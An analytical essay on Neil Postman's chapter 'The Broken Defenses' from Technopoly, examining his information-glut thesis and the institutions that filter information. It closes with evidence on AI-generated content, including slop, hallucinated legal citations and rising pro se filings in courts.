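# Neil Postman's "The Broken Defenses": information glut and the institutions that filter it

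## How can too much information harm a culture?

"The Broken Defenses" is the fifth chapter of Neil Postman's *Technopoly* (1992), a book about how technology affects the societies that adopt it. Postman argues in the chapter that a society needs protection from information as well as access to it. Courts, schools, families, political parties and religions provide this protection by keeping some information out and deciding how much weight the rest deserves. Postman uses the term "information glut" for when technology produces more information than these institutions can sort, weigh or connect to any purpose. The protection then fails, and people lose the means of telling what matters.

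Postman was an American media critic who chaired the Department of Communication Arts and Sciences at New York University and had written seventeen earlier books, including *Amusing Ourselves to Death*, about television. In *Technopoly* he sorts cultures by how much technology controls them. In a tool-using culture (every culture before the seventeenth century, on his account), people invent tools to solve pressing physical problems or to serve their religion, art and politics, and their beliefs limit how the tools are used. Pope Innocent II, for example, could forbid the use of the crossbow against fellow Christians. In a technocracy, invention is central to how people think, and tradition is under threat but survives. The first technocracy was industrial England in the late 1700s. In a technopoly, tradition no longer counts, and people look to technology for authority, satisfaction and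 direction. Postman knew of one example, the United States (chapter 3, page 48, and chapter 5, page 71, in the 1993 Vintage paperback). He grants in chapter 1 that every technology is both a burden and a blessing (pages 4 and 5), and he did not oppose machines as such.

### From the printing press to junk mail

Chapter 4 gives the history behind the claim. Fifty years after Gutenberg built his press, printers had turned out more than eight million books (page 61), and Postman reads two later developments as attempts to cope. Printers reworked the book itself. They numbered its pages, which made accurate indexes and cross-references possible, and they added section heads and title pages. The English meanwhile opened schools. England had 34 in 1480 and 444 by 1660 (page 62), and their curriculum marked off the part of all this print that a pupil should attend to. (Postman makes that one school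 for every twelve square miles, which must be a slip. England covers about 50,000 square miles, so 444 schools come to one for every 113. One school every ten or twelve miles would fit.)

Postman argues that from the early seventeenth century to the mid-nineteenth, no new technology much changed the form, volume or speed of information (page 65), and that Western societies used these two hundred years to build institutions suited to print, including representative government. His argument depends heavily on this pause, because he uses it to explain why one information explosion did no lasting harm and the next one did. The pause is open to doubt, though, because newspapers spread during the same period. Postman mentions them but counts them as a use of the press, not as a new technology. If they do count as a new technology, the pause was much less complete than he suggests.

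The telegraph ended a pause between new information technologies. Until then, messages had travelled no faster than a train, about 35 miles an hour, and people had mostly wanted local information to help with a problem they had. Now newspapers could sell news from anywhere to readers who could do nothing about it. The day after Samuel Morse's famous demonstration, the *Baltimore Patriot* used his line to report what the House of Representatives had done about Oregon. Within two years, Postman writes, a newspaper's fortunes depended on how much news it carried, how far away the news came from and how fast it arrived (page 68). Photography appeared at about the same time as the telegraph, and broadcasting and computers followed without a comparable pause.

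By the early 1990s Americans had 260,000 billboards, took 41 million photographs a day and received more than 60 billion pieces of junk mail a year (page 69). Postman gives no source for these counts. For a population of some 250 million, the junk mail comes to about 240 pieces per person a year, or two every three days, which is too little to overwhelm anyone.

Postman complains about the quantity of information, and also that it arrives for no one in particular and has no connection to any purpose (page 70). He thinks more of it would not help with the troubles people have. He asks whether wars, hunger, crime or divorce come from a lack of information, and answers that very few problems do (page 60). That claim is too strong. When doctors do not know what causes a disease, their problem is a lack of information. Ten pages later, Postman grants that cultures can suffer grievously from having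 too little.

### The loop

In Chapter 5 (p. 72), Postman draws a pattern from the history. Technology increases the supply of information, which strains the society's control mechanisms, meaning any institution or technique that limits what people must attend to and how much weight they give it. The society responds by adding new mechanisms, but some of these are technical, and technical mechanisms produce more information, which strains the controls again. Once nobody can control the supply, Postman expects a general breakdown, in which people find no meaning in their experience, lose their capacity to remember and have difficulty imagining a reasonable future.

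Jake Meador, editor of the Christian magazine Mere Orthodoxy, gives an everyday example. He lives in Lincoln, Nebraska, and deals with almost everyone in his working life through Signal, Discord, Slack, text messages and email. These bring him more messages than he would otherwise get, and the notifications make it hard to work. So he has installed Freedom, a program that blocks distracting software on his computer, and silenced every app on his phone except calls and texts. He also often leaves the phone on "do not disturb", with exceptions for his parents, his wife and his publisher. He had to find out about these tools and settings, learn how to use them and set them up, so reducing the information he received first required him to take in more.

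Meador offers this as an illustration of Postman's point. It shows that the last step of the loop happens, but not that the step outweighs the benefit. He learned the settings once, and they spare him interruptions every day. The loop would grow out of control only if each technical control added more to what people must attend to than it removed, and Postman argues only that each one adds something. The world's total supply of information could grow without limit and do no harm, as long as most of it never reached anyone.

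Postman's best candidate for a control that does more harm than good is bureaucracy. He draws on James Beniger's *The Control Revolution* (1986), a book about the methods industrial societies invented for processing information. Postman credits Beniger on page 63 and ranks the book among the three or four most important on its subject. He takes from Beniger the observation that a standard form saves effort by discarding detail. He then adds what he calls the "bureaucracy effect" (pages 85 and 86), in which techniques for managing information require staff, the staff generate information, and new offices form to manage the old ones.

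Postman gives no figures for this either, and another of Beniger's cases, which he retells on pages 84 and 85, is evidence against it. Before 1884, towns a mile or two apart could keep different times, which caused trouble for the railways. Dividing the world into 24 time zones solved the problem. This was a purely technical control, yet Postman reports no flood of new information after it. So only some technical controls feed the loop, and he gives no rule to predict which ones.

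### The immune system

Postman calls all of a culture's control mechanisms its information immune system. An organism needs its cells to grow in order to live, but unchecked growth wrecks its organs, and the immune system prevents this by destroying unwanted cells. Institutions do the same to unwanted information (pages 72 and 73). Postman rightly puts "destroying" in quotation marks, since he writes that institutions sometimes deny people access but mostly direct how much value people should give to what they hear.

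Postman (1990) used the phrase "cultural AIDS" before the book appeared. In *Informing Ourselves to Death*, a speech to the German Informatics Society in Stuttgart on 11 October 1990, he said that "our information immune system is inoperable" and that "we suffer from a kind of cultural AIDS". In the book he adds a pun, making the letters stand for "Anti-Information Deficiency Syndrome" (page 63), a shortage of whatever counteracts information. The pun is in doubtful taste, but the comparison fits in one respect. AIDS kills largely by disabling the body's defences, so that patients die of infections a healthy person would survive. Postman likewise thinks that people now believe claims that an intact culture would have dismissed.

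The passage's biology is shaky. The immune system mainly fights infection by bacteria, viruses and parasites. It also destroys some cancerous cells, but mechanisms inside cells are the main control on ordinary cell growth. Postman describes a defence against tumours as immunity, but this does his argument little damage, because uncontrolled growth suits his subject better than infection would. Every culture has to produce its own information, and he objects to the excess.

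The more serious gap in the analogy is that it doesn't account for defences that are too strong. An overactive immune system also does harm, attacking the body's own tissue in autoimmune disease and reacting violently to harmless things in allergy. The book contains cultural examples of this. On page 59, Postman describes Cardinal Bellarmine and the other churchmen who tried to stop Galileo as defending the coherence of their world. They were, but they were also keeping out something true. Postman knew the danger, and on page 80 he condemns any fundamentalism that decrees death for blasphemous words. But he offers no test for whether a culture is protecting itself or attacking its own best knowledge.

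### The éclair study

Postman offers a prank as a sign that the defences are down (pages 56 to 58). He would find a colleague who had not yet read the morning's *New York Times* and recommend a made-up article in it. In one version, researchers at the University of Minnesota had found that the best way to lose weight is to eat a normal diet plus three chocolate éclairs a day, thanks to a nutrient called "encomial dyoxin". In another, neurophysiologists at Johns Hopkins had tested more than 1,200 people over five years and found that jogging lowers intelligence. About two-thirds of the colleagues believed him, or at least did not wholly disbelieve him.

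Postman explains the effect with a deck of cards. Someone turning over a new deck card by card expects the ten of spades after the nine and would be surprised to see the three of diamonds. In a shuffled deck, no card is surprising. In his view, medieval Christians had an ordered picture of the world, like the new deck, so a strange claim stood out. Modern people's picture of the world is more like the shuffled deck, and in Postman's words, "we believe because there is no reason not to believe".

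The prank is weak evidence that information glut makes people credulous. Postman does not say how many times he tried it, and the details changed between his Stuttgart talk and the book. In Stuttgart he spoke of Harvard, six éclairs a day, and "most people", while the book gives the proportion as two-thirds. Counting everyone who did "not wholly disbelieve" is also generous, since a polite person might say "Really? Is that possible?" to a colleague who is talking nonsense. Postman would also need to show that people with less information believed fewer absurdities, but he offers no such comparison and quotes Bernard Shaw's opinion that the average person today is about as credulous as the average person in the Middle Ages.

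Postman's prank could even be used against his argument. His victims did have a filter, since they relied on institutions to decide what to take seriously. They gave the claim weight because they thought it came from a respected university by way of the *Times* and a colleague they trusted, and Postman notes that citing Minnesota or Johns Hopkins worked better than citing Stanford or MIT. The filter failed because he had falsely attributed the claim to those institutions. In fairness, he appeals at the outset to the reader's "sense of whimsy", and it would be unkind to judge a joke as if it were an experiment.

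### Is overload new?

Postman writes on page 61 that the world has never before confronted information glut, but on page 62 he writes that the printed book created an "information crisis" very early on. Historians have found a good deal of evidence for the later claim, that print caused such a crisis.

The historian Ann Blair (2011), in *Too Much to Know*, traces the complaint back to antiquity. Ancient and medieval scholars protested that there were too many books, and managed them with collections of excerpts under subject headings and, from the thirteenth century, alphabetical indexes. Print spread the feeling to a much larger educated public. In her *Boston Globe* essay *Information Overload, the Early Years*, Blair quotes the humanist Erasmus asking whether anywhere on earth was free of "these swarms of new books". In another passage from the essay, reprinted in Shelf Awareness' *Life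 in 1500* (2010), Erasmus complains that in such a flood even books that might have done some good lose their goodness, an argument close to Postman's thesis and more than 450 years older.

The remedies bear on the loop even more directly than the complaints do, because a reference book is a technical control on information that consists of more information. These books grew from edition to edition, as the loop requires. One standard work, the *Polyanthea*, went through more than 40 editions and had reached 2.5 million words by the early seventeenth century, and the largest reference book passed 10 million. In 1689, Blair relates, a German professor named Vincent Placcius published instructions for a note closet with hooks for slips of paper under 3,000 topics. Yet no breakdown followed, and Europe was on its way into the eighteenth century, which Postman himself holds up as the standard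 of excellence in the use of reason (page 66).

Postman could reply that Europe had two quiet centuries to absorb print, whereas there have not been even two quiet decades since the telegraph. He could also appeal to scale. According to a Harvard Gazette profile of Blair (2003), overload persists today "on a far greater scale than in the past", and a problem that once affected scholars now affects everyone who receives mail. Postman makes a stronger reply in *Home Alone with Technology*, a mid-1990s interview by Norman Clark. He maintains that all earlier cultures suffered from a scarcity of information, that inventors set out to end it from the 1840s onward, and that within about a hundred years they had succeeded and so created the opposite problem.

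Blair's evidence weakens that last version, since a scholar with more books than he can read is not suffering from scarcity. It doesn't refute the argument from scale, but that argument makes glut a matter of degree, and Postman never says how much information is too much.

Wanless (2025), in *The Information Animal*, finds one pattern running from ancient Athens to COVID-19 and sees it again in the response to AI. A new technology spreads information more widely and faster, fresh ideas challenge old beliefs, some people use the new tools to win power or make money, conflict follows, and societies try in vain to control the flow. Most of this fits Postman's account, but he believes that institutions once did control information and that people are worse off since they stopped. If control has always failed, the cultural immune system he describes never worked, so its breakdown can't explain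 the harm.

Clay Shirky, who also taught at New York University, put the objection most bluntly in a December 2008 interview with Russ Juskalian for the *Columbia Journalism Review*, saying that "there is no such thing as information overload, there's only filter failure". He argued that the library of Alexandria already held more than one person could deal with in a lifetime. Customers don't feel overloaded in a large bookshop because they are used to the cataloguing system, but they would be wading through junk if the same stock were tipped into the street. *Clay Shirky on the Need for Better Information Filters*, a blogger's notes on a talk Shirky gave that year, adds an economic explanation. Printing a book cost a lot, so publishers had to choose what to print, and their caution worked as a filter for quality. The internet removed that filter by cutting the cost of publishing to almost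 nothing.

Shirky's argument mostly restates Postman's diagnosis. Postman defines technopoly on page 72 as what happens to a society when its defences against information glut have broken down, and a broken defence is a failed filter. Both men think the damage is deep. *Strategy for dealing with information overload* (2009), another blog post on the talk, quotes Shirky's remark that the old filters broke "for structural reasons". Filter failure is also hard to separate from overload, because cheap publishing both removed the publishers' filter and increased the volume of information.

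Shirky argues that nothing much is wrong. He told Juskalian that twenty-year-olds never talk about information overload, and that the complaint comes from older people who grew up with card catalogues and from gatekeepers who did well out of the old system. Postman could hardly object to the point about gatekeepers, since he listed schoolteachers among the holders of a "knowledge monopoly" that printing created (page 10). The silence of the young would not have reassured him, because he thought it strange that so few people had noticed the problem (page 60). This makes Postman's claim of harm hard to test. If complaints and their absence both count as evidence of harm, a test needs some other kind of evidence.

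The two men disagree over the remedy. Shirky wanted new filters and had hopes for services whose users sort material for one another, such as Digg, del.icio.us and Google Reader (which Google closed in 2013). In Postman's view, new filters feed the loop. When Clark suggested software that would gather news to suit each reader's interests, Postman also objected that it would increase fragmentation. A school curriculum, he argued, rests on a common culture that includes things everyone should know about, and a filter built around one person's interests does not provide for that. A bookshop's catalogue helps a customer who already wants Auden to find his work, but it does not establish whether Auden is worth anyone's time, which is the kind of question Postman expected schools, churches and families to settle.

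## How do institutions filter information, and what replaces them?

Postman argues that an institution can filter information only if it has a theory, meaning a shared idea of what the institution is for. People use the theory to judge which information is relevant and ignore the rest. In Chapter 5, he applies this to courts, schools, families, political parties, religion and the state. When their theories fail, he argues, a society falls back on bureaucracy, experts and devices such as tests and polls. These also reduce the amount of information, but their only purpose is efficiency.

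### Courts and schools

Courts are the clearest case (pages 73 and 74). Thousands of events may bear on even a simple dispute, and a trial that admitted them all would never end. So judges mostly keep out personal opinion and hearsay (a witness's report of what someone else said outside court), and jurors do not hear the lawyers argue about which evidence to admit. These rules follow from a theory of justice. Postman oversimplifies when he says that nobody may mention a defendant's previous convictions, since American prosecutors can often bring up some of them if the defendant testifies.

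Postman thought the courts still filtered information well. Biology, psychology and sociology had strained legal theory, but the rules of relevance had stayed fairly stable. He suggested that Americans overuse the courts because their other institutions no longer settle anything. He would not say how long the courts could keep filling this role. In chapter 7 he cites M. Ethan Katsch, who wrote about electronic media and the law and worried that a system of precedent becomes unworkable when lawyers can find too many cases.

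Postman does not ask why the courts did better than the rest. One likely reason is that people can challenge a court's decisions about what evidence to admit. Lawyers argue over disputed evidence, a judge applies published rules, and the losing side can appeal. This gives a court some chance of learning that it wrongly excluded something. A family or a church usually has no such procedure.

A school filters information through its curriculum. A college uses its catalogue to tell students what they ought to think about and, by omission, what they ought not to. New York University, for example, offered no courses in astrology, creationism or dianetics (the theory of the mind from which L. Ron Hubbard developed Scientology). Postman says this filter weakened because people stopped agreeing on what counts as legitimate knowledge. The main symptom he gives is "cultural literacy", the idea, popularized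 by E. D. Hirsch Jr., that educated Americans should master a list of thousands of names, places, dates and sayings. Postman says this mistakes the disease for the cure. But a list of a few thousand items leaves out nearly everything, so by his own definition it is a severe filter, though it lacks a reason for what it includes.

### Families

The kind of family Postman describes developed in Europe in the late eighteenth century (pages 75 and 76). It was based on the theory that people need emotional protection from a cold and competitive society. Adults avoided certain words and topics in front of children, and by keeping these "secrets" they defined what a child was. Postman takes part of this from the historian Christopher Lasch, who wrote that families also preserved separatist religions, foreign languages and local lore. That is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single cultural immune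 system. An immigrant family that kept its own language preserved information that the local school left out, so the two filters worked against each other.

Postman supports his claim that families can no longer do this only by calling it "obvious to everyone". He offers no data on what parents forbade in 1890 or 1990, or on what their children found out anyway. He had made a longer case in *The Disappearance of Childhood* (1982), which puts much of the blame on television. That book also helps explain why television would weaken the family when, according to the chapter, the spread of print strengthened it by forcing parents to become guardians. Postman argued that children must learn to read before they can get much from books, whereas they can watch television without any training. This is plausible, but it makes the kind of technology more important than the amount of information.

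### Political parties

Postman grew up in a Democratic household (pages 76 and 77). The family's theory was that people need protection, that the Democrats protected the working class, and that the Republicans served the rich. The family therefore took information from Democrats as probably true, unless it came from Southern Democrats, and information from Republicans as rubbish. One uncle, a truck driver, voted Republican, so the family thought he was either stupid or crazy.

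Postman never says how parties lost this power. He only lists them among the institutions whose theories the flood of information has "laid waste". But recent evidence from the United States suggests that his family's rule still holds. Pew Research Center's *The Political Gap in Americans’ News Sources* (2025) surveyed 9,482 adults about 30 news sources. Among Democrats, 58% trusted CNN and 14% distrusted it, while among Republicans 21% trusted it and 58% distrusted it. The pattern was reversed for Fox News, which 56% of Republicans trusted and 64% of Democrats distrusted. Still, about a fifth of each party regularly got news from the other side's favourite channel.

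Experiments on headlines test whether people believe a claim better than measures of trust in a channel do. Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues (2024), in *When politics trumps truth*, studied supporters and opponents of Donald Trump during the 2020 campaign, first in a sample of 630 people and then in one of 1,100. They invented headlines, left off the sources and disguised the study as one about memory and communication. According to Stanford's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth*, the false headlines included "Trump Beats Grandmaster Chess Champion" and one about Trump at a Halloween orgy dressed as the Pope. People on both sides, including those who did well on a reasoning test, believed false headlines that suited their politics more than true ones that did not. The bias was stronger for true news than for false, so politics mainly led people to reject unwelcome facts.

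Earlier studies had found that truth mattered much more than politics, and a 2021 review put the difference at more than four to one. The Stanford team attributes those results to the studies' methods, such as telling participants what the study was about. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, make the disagreement less stark. In *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (2024), people were more willing to call a headline true if it suited their party, but this had no clear effect on their ability to tell true headlines from false ones. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* reports a similar result from 31 samples in 14 papers. So a Republican and a Democrat may be equally good at spotting false headlines, while each demands more proof of whatever helps the other party. Postman says a party's theory works this way, giving information different weight according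 to its politics.

None of this proves that partisanship is stronger than it was in Postman's childhood, because nobody ran such experiments then. He could also reply that the party no longer does the filtering. In the Pew survey, 31% of Republicans trusted *The Joe Rogan Experience*, a podcast, while only about a quarter trusted any one of the big three broadcast networks. But if people still use party loyalty to decide whom to believe, information glut has not destroyed that filter. Its survival is not much comfort, though, because much of the information it keeps out is true.

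### Religion and the state

Religion and the state filter information through stories about where people came from and what their purpose is. Believers learned from the Bible what to do and which words, ideas and images to avoid. Postman thinks the Bible's weakness was its literal, detailed account of the world's origin, which left no room for what astronomers saw through the telescope. He reads the trials of Galileo and John Scopes as disputes over what information to admit (page 78). Tennessee prosecuted Scopes, a teacher, in 1925 for teaching evolution. Postman says the Bible's defenders were defeated, and that its moral authority suffered along with its account of nature. They did win in court, where both Galileo and Scopes were convicted, but the convictions didn't stop the information from spreading.

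Postman claims that people without a serious religious tradition "make no moral decisions, only practical ones". This is wrong, because an atheist who refuses to lie to get a job has made a moral decision, and an impractical one. Postman also says that fewer and fewer people have such a tradition. Alexander Star objected in *The New Republic* in 1992 that new tools do not necessarily extinguish older beliefs. In Gallup's polls at the time, more than half of Americans called religion very important in their lives. The proportion has since fallen, as Postman would have expected.

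Postman's example of a political story is Marxism, which was collapsing as he wrote. It taught more than a billion people that class conflict causes oppression and that the working class must triumph in the end. Then television, films, telephones and fax machines brought news that workers in capitalist countries were richer and freer. He warns that those who gave up the theory no longer know whom to believe (page 81).

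Many Westerners expected liberal democracy to fill the gap. "The End of History?", by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, had argued that liberalism had defeated all its rivals. Postman answers that the meaning of liberal democracy has changed. For Adams, Jefferson and Paine, it was part of God's plan and gave people duties as well as rights, whereas in a technopoly it means something closer to the freedom to buy things. He quotes Václav Havel, the new president of Czechoslovakia, who told the US Congress that moral action requires responsibility to something higher than family, country, firm or success. Postman concludes that the one remaining ideological conflict is between eighteenth-century liberal democracy and technopoly. He may be right that consumer choice is a poor guide to what matters, but he does not show that information caused the change in liberal democracy. Growing prosperity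 would explain it just as well.

### What breaks a theory?

Postman admits that his family's view of Republicans was an oversimplification, but says every theory is one (page 77). The rule of law, a curriculum, and a family's idea of a child all simplify. People can use a theory to sort information only because it leaves so much out. New information can break a theory for the same reason, by revealing something it should not have left out. Postman says that when there is too much information to sustain any theory, information becomes essentially meaningless.

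Postman treats two kinds of failure as one here. A theory can fail because new information contradicts it, or because people have too much information to apply it. Only the second is information glut, and his best examples are of the first. In January 1610 Galileo needed only a few nights to find moons circling Jupiter, which meant that not everything in the heavens circled the earth. Marxism suffered from the news that Western workers had cars and could vote, a fairly simple fact that communist governments had gone to great trouble to hide. In both cases people lost a comforting story because it was false. Katsch's worry about precedent fits Postman's thesis better, because the law is sound but lawyers have too much of it.

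Institutions can also ruin their own authority. A review of Postman's book on the website Ethics and Culture agrees with most of it but adds that many institutions have violated people's trust or been accused of doing so. In 2002, for example, the *Boston Globe* revealed that the Catholic archdiocese of Boston had moved priests accused of abusing children from parish to parish. Catholics who stopped trusting their bishops after that had previously had too little information, not too much, because the church had controlled it.

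### Forms, experts and tests

Postman says that with the old theories gone, Americans rely on technical means of control, the first of which is bureaucracy. He grants that a standard form with only a few boxes is sometimes what a problem needs, but he objects to bureaucracy's reason for leaving things out. Courts exclude hearsay because of beliefs about justice, and universities exclude astrology because of beliefs about knowledge, but a bureaucracy excludes whatever does not help it run efficiently. For example, the officials who divided the world into time zones in 1884 left out the idea of "God's own time", a phrase the novelist Marie Corelli later used against Summer Time.

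Postman's distinction is useful but less clear than he makes it. American judges may also exclude relevant evidence merely because it would waste time, and a form can leave things out for moral reasons. If a pension application has no box for the applicant's religion or for the name of a cousin in the ministry, the official has to treat applicants alike, which most helps those without connections. Impartiality of this kind is a moral theory, contrary to Postman's claim that bureaucracy has none except efficiency.

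Postman's "bureaucracy effect" describes how a bureaucracy created to serve an institution comes to control it. Suppose a hospital wants to save nurses' time and asks them to record how they spend each shift. Someone must read the records, the readers need a manager, and the manager wants a monthly summary, which the nurses must help to write. The hospital now has more information to handle than before, and its staff may come to think of care mainly in terms of efficiency. In chapter 8, Postman describes a real case of the first steps. From 1817 Sylvanus Thayer ran the military academy at West Point through daily, weekly and monthly written reports, and his graduates took the method into industry. One of them, Daniel Tyler, timed the work at the Springfield Armory in 1832 and set a norm for every job. But Postman reports that productivity there rose dramatically and costs fell, so the extra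 paperwork seems to have been worth it.

Postman uses Adolf Eichmann as his model of the bureaucrat, citing his claim to his judges that he had dealt only with the technical problem of moving people (page 87). The example is badly chosen because Eichmann was a committed Nazi who found it convenient to present himself in court as a clerk. In Argentina in the 1950s, he had boasted to a sympathetic journalist about his part in the murder of the Jews.

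Experts are the second substitute. Since nobody can know more than a small part of what there is to know, an expert sifts one field and applies what is useful. Postman thinks this works for rockets and sewers, less well for medicine, and disastrously for family life, and he says there can be no experts in child-rearing (page 88). Advice on infant sleep is a counterexample. In 1992, the year he published this claim, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents to stop putting babies to sleep on their fronts, and over the following decade the rate of sudden infant death in the United States fell by about half. Postman could fairly answer that Benjamin Spock, the most famous child-rearing expert, had recommended the front for years. But researchers found the mistake by comparing the numbers, and neither tradition nor a mother's instinct would have revealed it.

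The third substitute is technical machinery, by which Postman means tests, taxonomies and polls more than computers. He compares the IQ test to HAGOTH, a $1,500 device that measured stress in a caller's voice but labeled the result truth (a green light) or lies (a red light). Similarly, an IQ test measures how well someone answers certain questions, but institutions treat the score as the person's intelligence. Following the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, Postman calls this reification, or turning an abstract word into a thing. He is right about the danger, but he goes too far in saying the test signifies nothing. IQ scores predict school grades fairly well, which is useful to know as long as nobody mistakes the scores for a measure of human worth.

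Polls have a similar fault, because the answer depends on how the question is worded. Postman tells of two priests who wrote to the Pope. One asked whether he might smoke while praying and was told no. The other asked whether he might pray while smoking and was told yes. In the spring of 1990 Postman sat in on a retreat where 23 Democratic congressmen discussed America's future with ten consultants, eight of them pollsters. None of the congressmen asked how the pollsters had worded their questions.

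Postman called the people who run this machinery priests, including psychologists and sociologists (page 90). Lorin Hochstein, who studies failures in software systems, replies in Surfing Complexity's *Re-reading Technopoly* (2025) that social scientists never gained that role. Postman feared that people would trust psychology too much, but the field's reputation suffered in the replication crisis, when researchers repeated well-known experiments and often failed to get the same results. Hochstein also suspects that Postman, as a cultural critic, was protecting his own field.

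The objection succeeds against Postman's claims about experts but not against his claims about their tools. An employer may think psychology is nonsense and still give applicants a personality test. Hochstein agrees with much of the rest, and complains that whenever he argues for a different way of studying failures, he runs into the belief that what nobody can measure does not matter. The replication crisis also undermines Postman's view that social science produces only the obvious and the absurd, since the people who exposed the bad results were largely psychologists using statistics.

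### Who gets filtered out?

Filters exclude people as well as facts. In 1854 the Supreme Court of California overturned the conviction of George Hall, a white man, for murdering a Chinese miner. The court held that state law barred the Chinese witnesses from testifying against a white man. That too was a rule of evidence, and it followed from a theory. The version of liberal democracy that Postman prefers to Fukuyama's also excluded people, since Jefferson believed in God-given rights while owning hundreds of people.

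A 2026 blog post, *Technopoly: A Critique*, makes a similar complaint about Postman's account of the Middle Ages. The medieval church may have given Christians an orderly world, but the post cites the Jews and Muslims killed in the Crusades and the 4,500 Saxons executed on Charlemagne's orders. People outside an institution are less likely than its members to see its filtering as protection.

Postman anticipated some of this. After praising the power of religious theories, he writes that he is not arguing for fundamentalism of any kind, and that a Muslim, Christian or Jew can hold a "modified and temperate view" of religion (page 80). This makes clear that he does not want heretics killed, but it does not solve his problem. On the previous page, he describes strict fundamentalists as sealed off from unwanted information, and says this gives their actions meaning and clarity. Temperate believers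 let in Darwin, their neighbours' religion and many films. Either they still have enough protection, in which case a culture can admit far more information than he fears, or they do not, and he is recommending a filter that he thinks is broken.

Postman can sound nostalgic. The Christian Science Monitor's *Needed*, a warm review from April 1992, describes him as wanting to "reclaim the old family estates", a phrase that probably supports the charge more than the reviewer intended. Kaplan's *Postman* (1995) observes that he admits technology gives as well as takes away but is much more interested in the gloomy side. Postman mostly denied being nostalgic in a C-SPAN interview broadcast in August 1992. The host, Brian Lamb, asked whether anyone had studied if people in technopolies were happier than people in tool-using cultures. Postman didn't know, and thought a study would not help because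 the question was one of values. He added that he was not "a romantic completely", since most people before the eighteenth century were peasants with hard lives, and machinery had been their best hope.

He was partly right about the study, since no survey can settle how much comfort is worth giving up for a sense of purpose. But a study could test chapter 5's claims that information glut destroys people's peace of mind and weakens their memory.

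## Is AI-generated content overwhelming these institutions?

Postman died in 2003, nineteen years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so his readers have had to apply the idea of information glut to AI themselves. In *Neil Postman's 'Technopoly'*, Julian Girdham, an English teacher in Ireland, wrote in early 2025 that schools had had just over two years to get used to AI, compared with the two centuries Postman gives for adjusting to print. He complains that the Irish Department of Education already puts AI in the same category as sources a pupil can cite.

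In onepercentrule's *Crazy Talk, Stupid Talk*, a blogger who signs as Colin describes information glut as triviality drowning meaning, and gives opinion pieces written by GPT as an example. His complaint is closer to *Amusing Ourselves to Death*, which attacks entertainment, than to "The Broken Defenses", which argues that serious information also does harm if no institution sorts it.

Neither writer asks whether AI is breaking the institutions that Postman expected to do the sorting. The security expert Bruce Schneier takes up this question with Nathan Sanders in the essay *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), and they point to a filter that Postman overlooked. Many institutions relied on the difficulty of writing to limit how many people sent them anything. In February 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about five times its usual number of stories,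 many of them AI-generated, and temporarily stopped taking submissions.

An institution uses its theory, in Postman's sense, to judge whatever information arrives. AI increases the amount of information without changing the theory. The editors of *Clarkesworld* still knew what a good story was, but they couldn't read enough submissions to find one. This is a purer case of information glut than Postman's own examples of Galileo and Marxism.

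### What is AI slop?

AI slop usually means AI-generated content that people make quickly and in bulk to win attention. A well-known example is "Shrimp Jesus", images blending Jesus with shrimp that spam networks spread on Facebook in 2024. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026), a Columbia University report, describes a meeting where 20 people from technology companies, universities, journalism and advocacy groups could not agree on a definition. Some wanted the word to imply harm. Others pointed out that people enjoy a lot of slop, such as the "Italian Brainrot" videos starring Ballerina Cappuccina, a dancer with a coffee cup for a head.

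The report's introduction makes a claim that Postman could have made, that volume is "overwhelming human attention, institutional filters, and epistemic norms". The report gives no measurements to support this, and later calls the evidence of a general decline uneven. It also leaves open whether slop replaces better work or is only added to it. One maker of history videos, the French Whisperer, reported that his views had fallen by about 60% in a year and blamed AI, but he can't know what his former viewers are watching instead.

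The decline of Sora, OpenAI's app with a feed made up entirely of AI video, suggests the opposite. It peaked at around a million users, then fell below 500,000, and in March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the app. People evidently tolerate AI video when a platform mixes it into their feed, but few sought it out.

### Courts

The best figures are for courts. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions about parties who relied on material invented by AI, usually nonexistent precedents. The list had about 712 entries at the end of 2025, some 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to the software vendor Vaquill. That is an increase of about five a day.

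The number is still small compared with the roughly 150,000 civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions, that people file in American federal courts each year. Somebody noticed the problem in every case on the list, so the list is mostly a record of the filter working. Nobody knows how many invented precedents judges have missed.

Fake citations are at least easy to check, because a case either exists or it doesn't. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new state court rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Charlotin has built software that checks references automatically. *Handling Hallucinations* also cites a 2025 finding that even legal research systems which look up real documents before answering produce false information 17% to 33% of the time.

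A bigger change is that more people are suing without a lawyer. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) found that these people filed about 11% of federal civil cases for two decades, then 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The share rose most in disputes that depend on a well-told story, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and hardly at all in patent and securities fraud cases. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged 1% of complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. The 2024 and 2025 figures are reported in eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

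Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that AI detectors are unreliable and that Shah and Levy ignored other causes, such as the economy. Neither objection weakens their case much. The detector wrongly flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before ChatGPT, so false alarms can't explain a figure of 18%. And the share of people suing without a lawyer barely changed during the Great Recession. Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise, but they are probably right that it played a part.

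*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) finds that total filings grew by only 2.9% from the period before ChatGPT to the period after. Filings by people without lawyers grew by 55%, from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter, while filings by lawyers fell slightly. But cases without lawyers take more of a judge's time, because the judge must read the papers generously and often explain the procedure. By mid-2025, in the courts Shah and Levy could examine, such cases were generating more than two and a half times as many docket entries (motions, responses, orders and so on) in their first six months as they had before AI. Unlike a magazine, which can stop taking submissions for a few months, federal courts can't refuse to take cases, and only Congress can give them more judges.

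So judges have more to do, but they still seem able to tell a good case from a bad one. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI drafting cited more law than others, yet courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. A polished complaint no longer suggests that someone who knew the law had looked at the case, so judges have to read further to find out.

Georgetown's best objection is a moral one, that the study treats people as a burden for using the only legal help they can afford. The difficulty of writing a complaint kept out bad cases, but it also kept out good cases from people who could not afford a lawyer. This filter was not based on any theory of justice, and Postman would have had trouble defending it.

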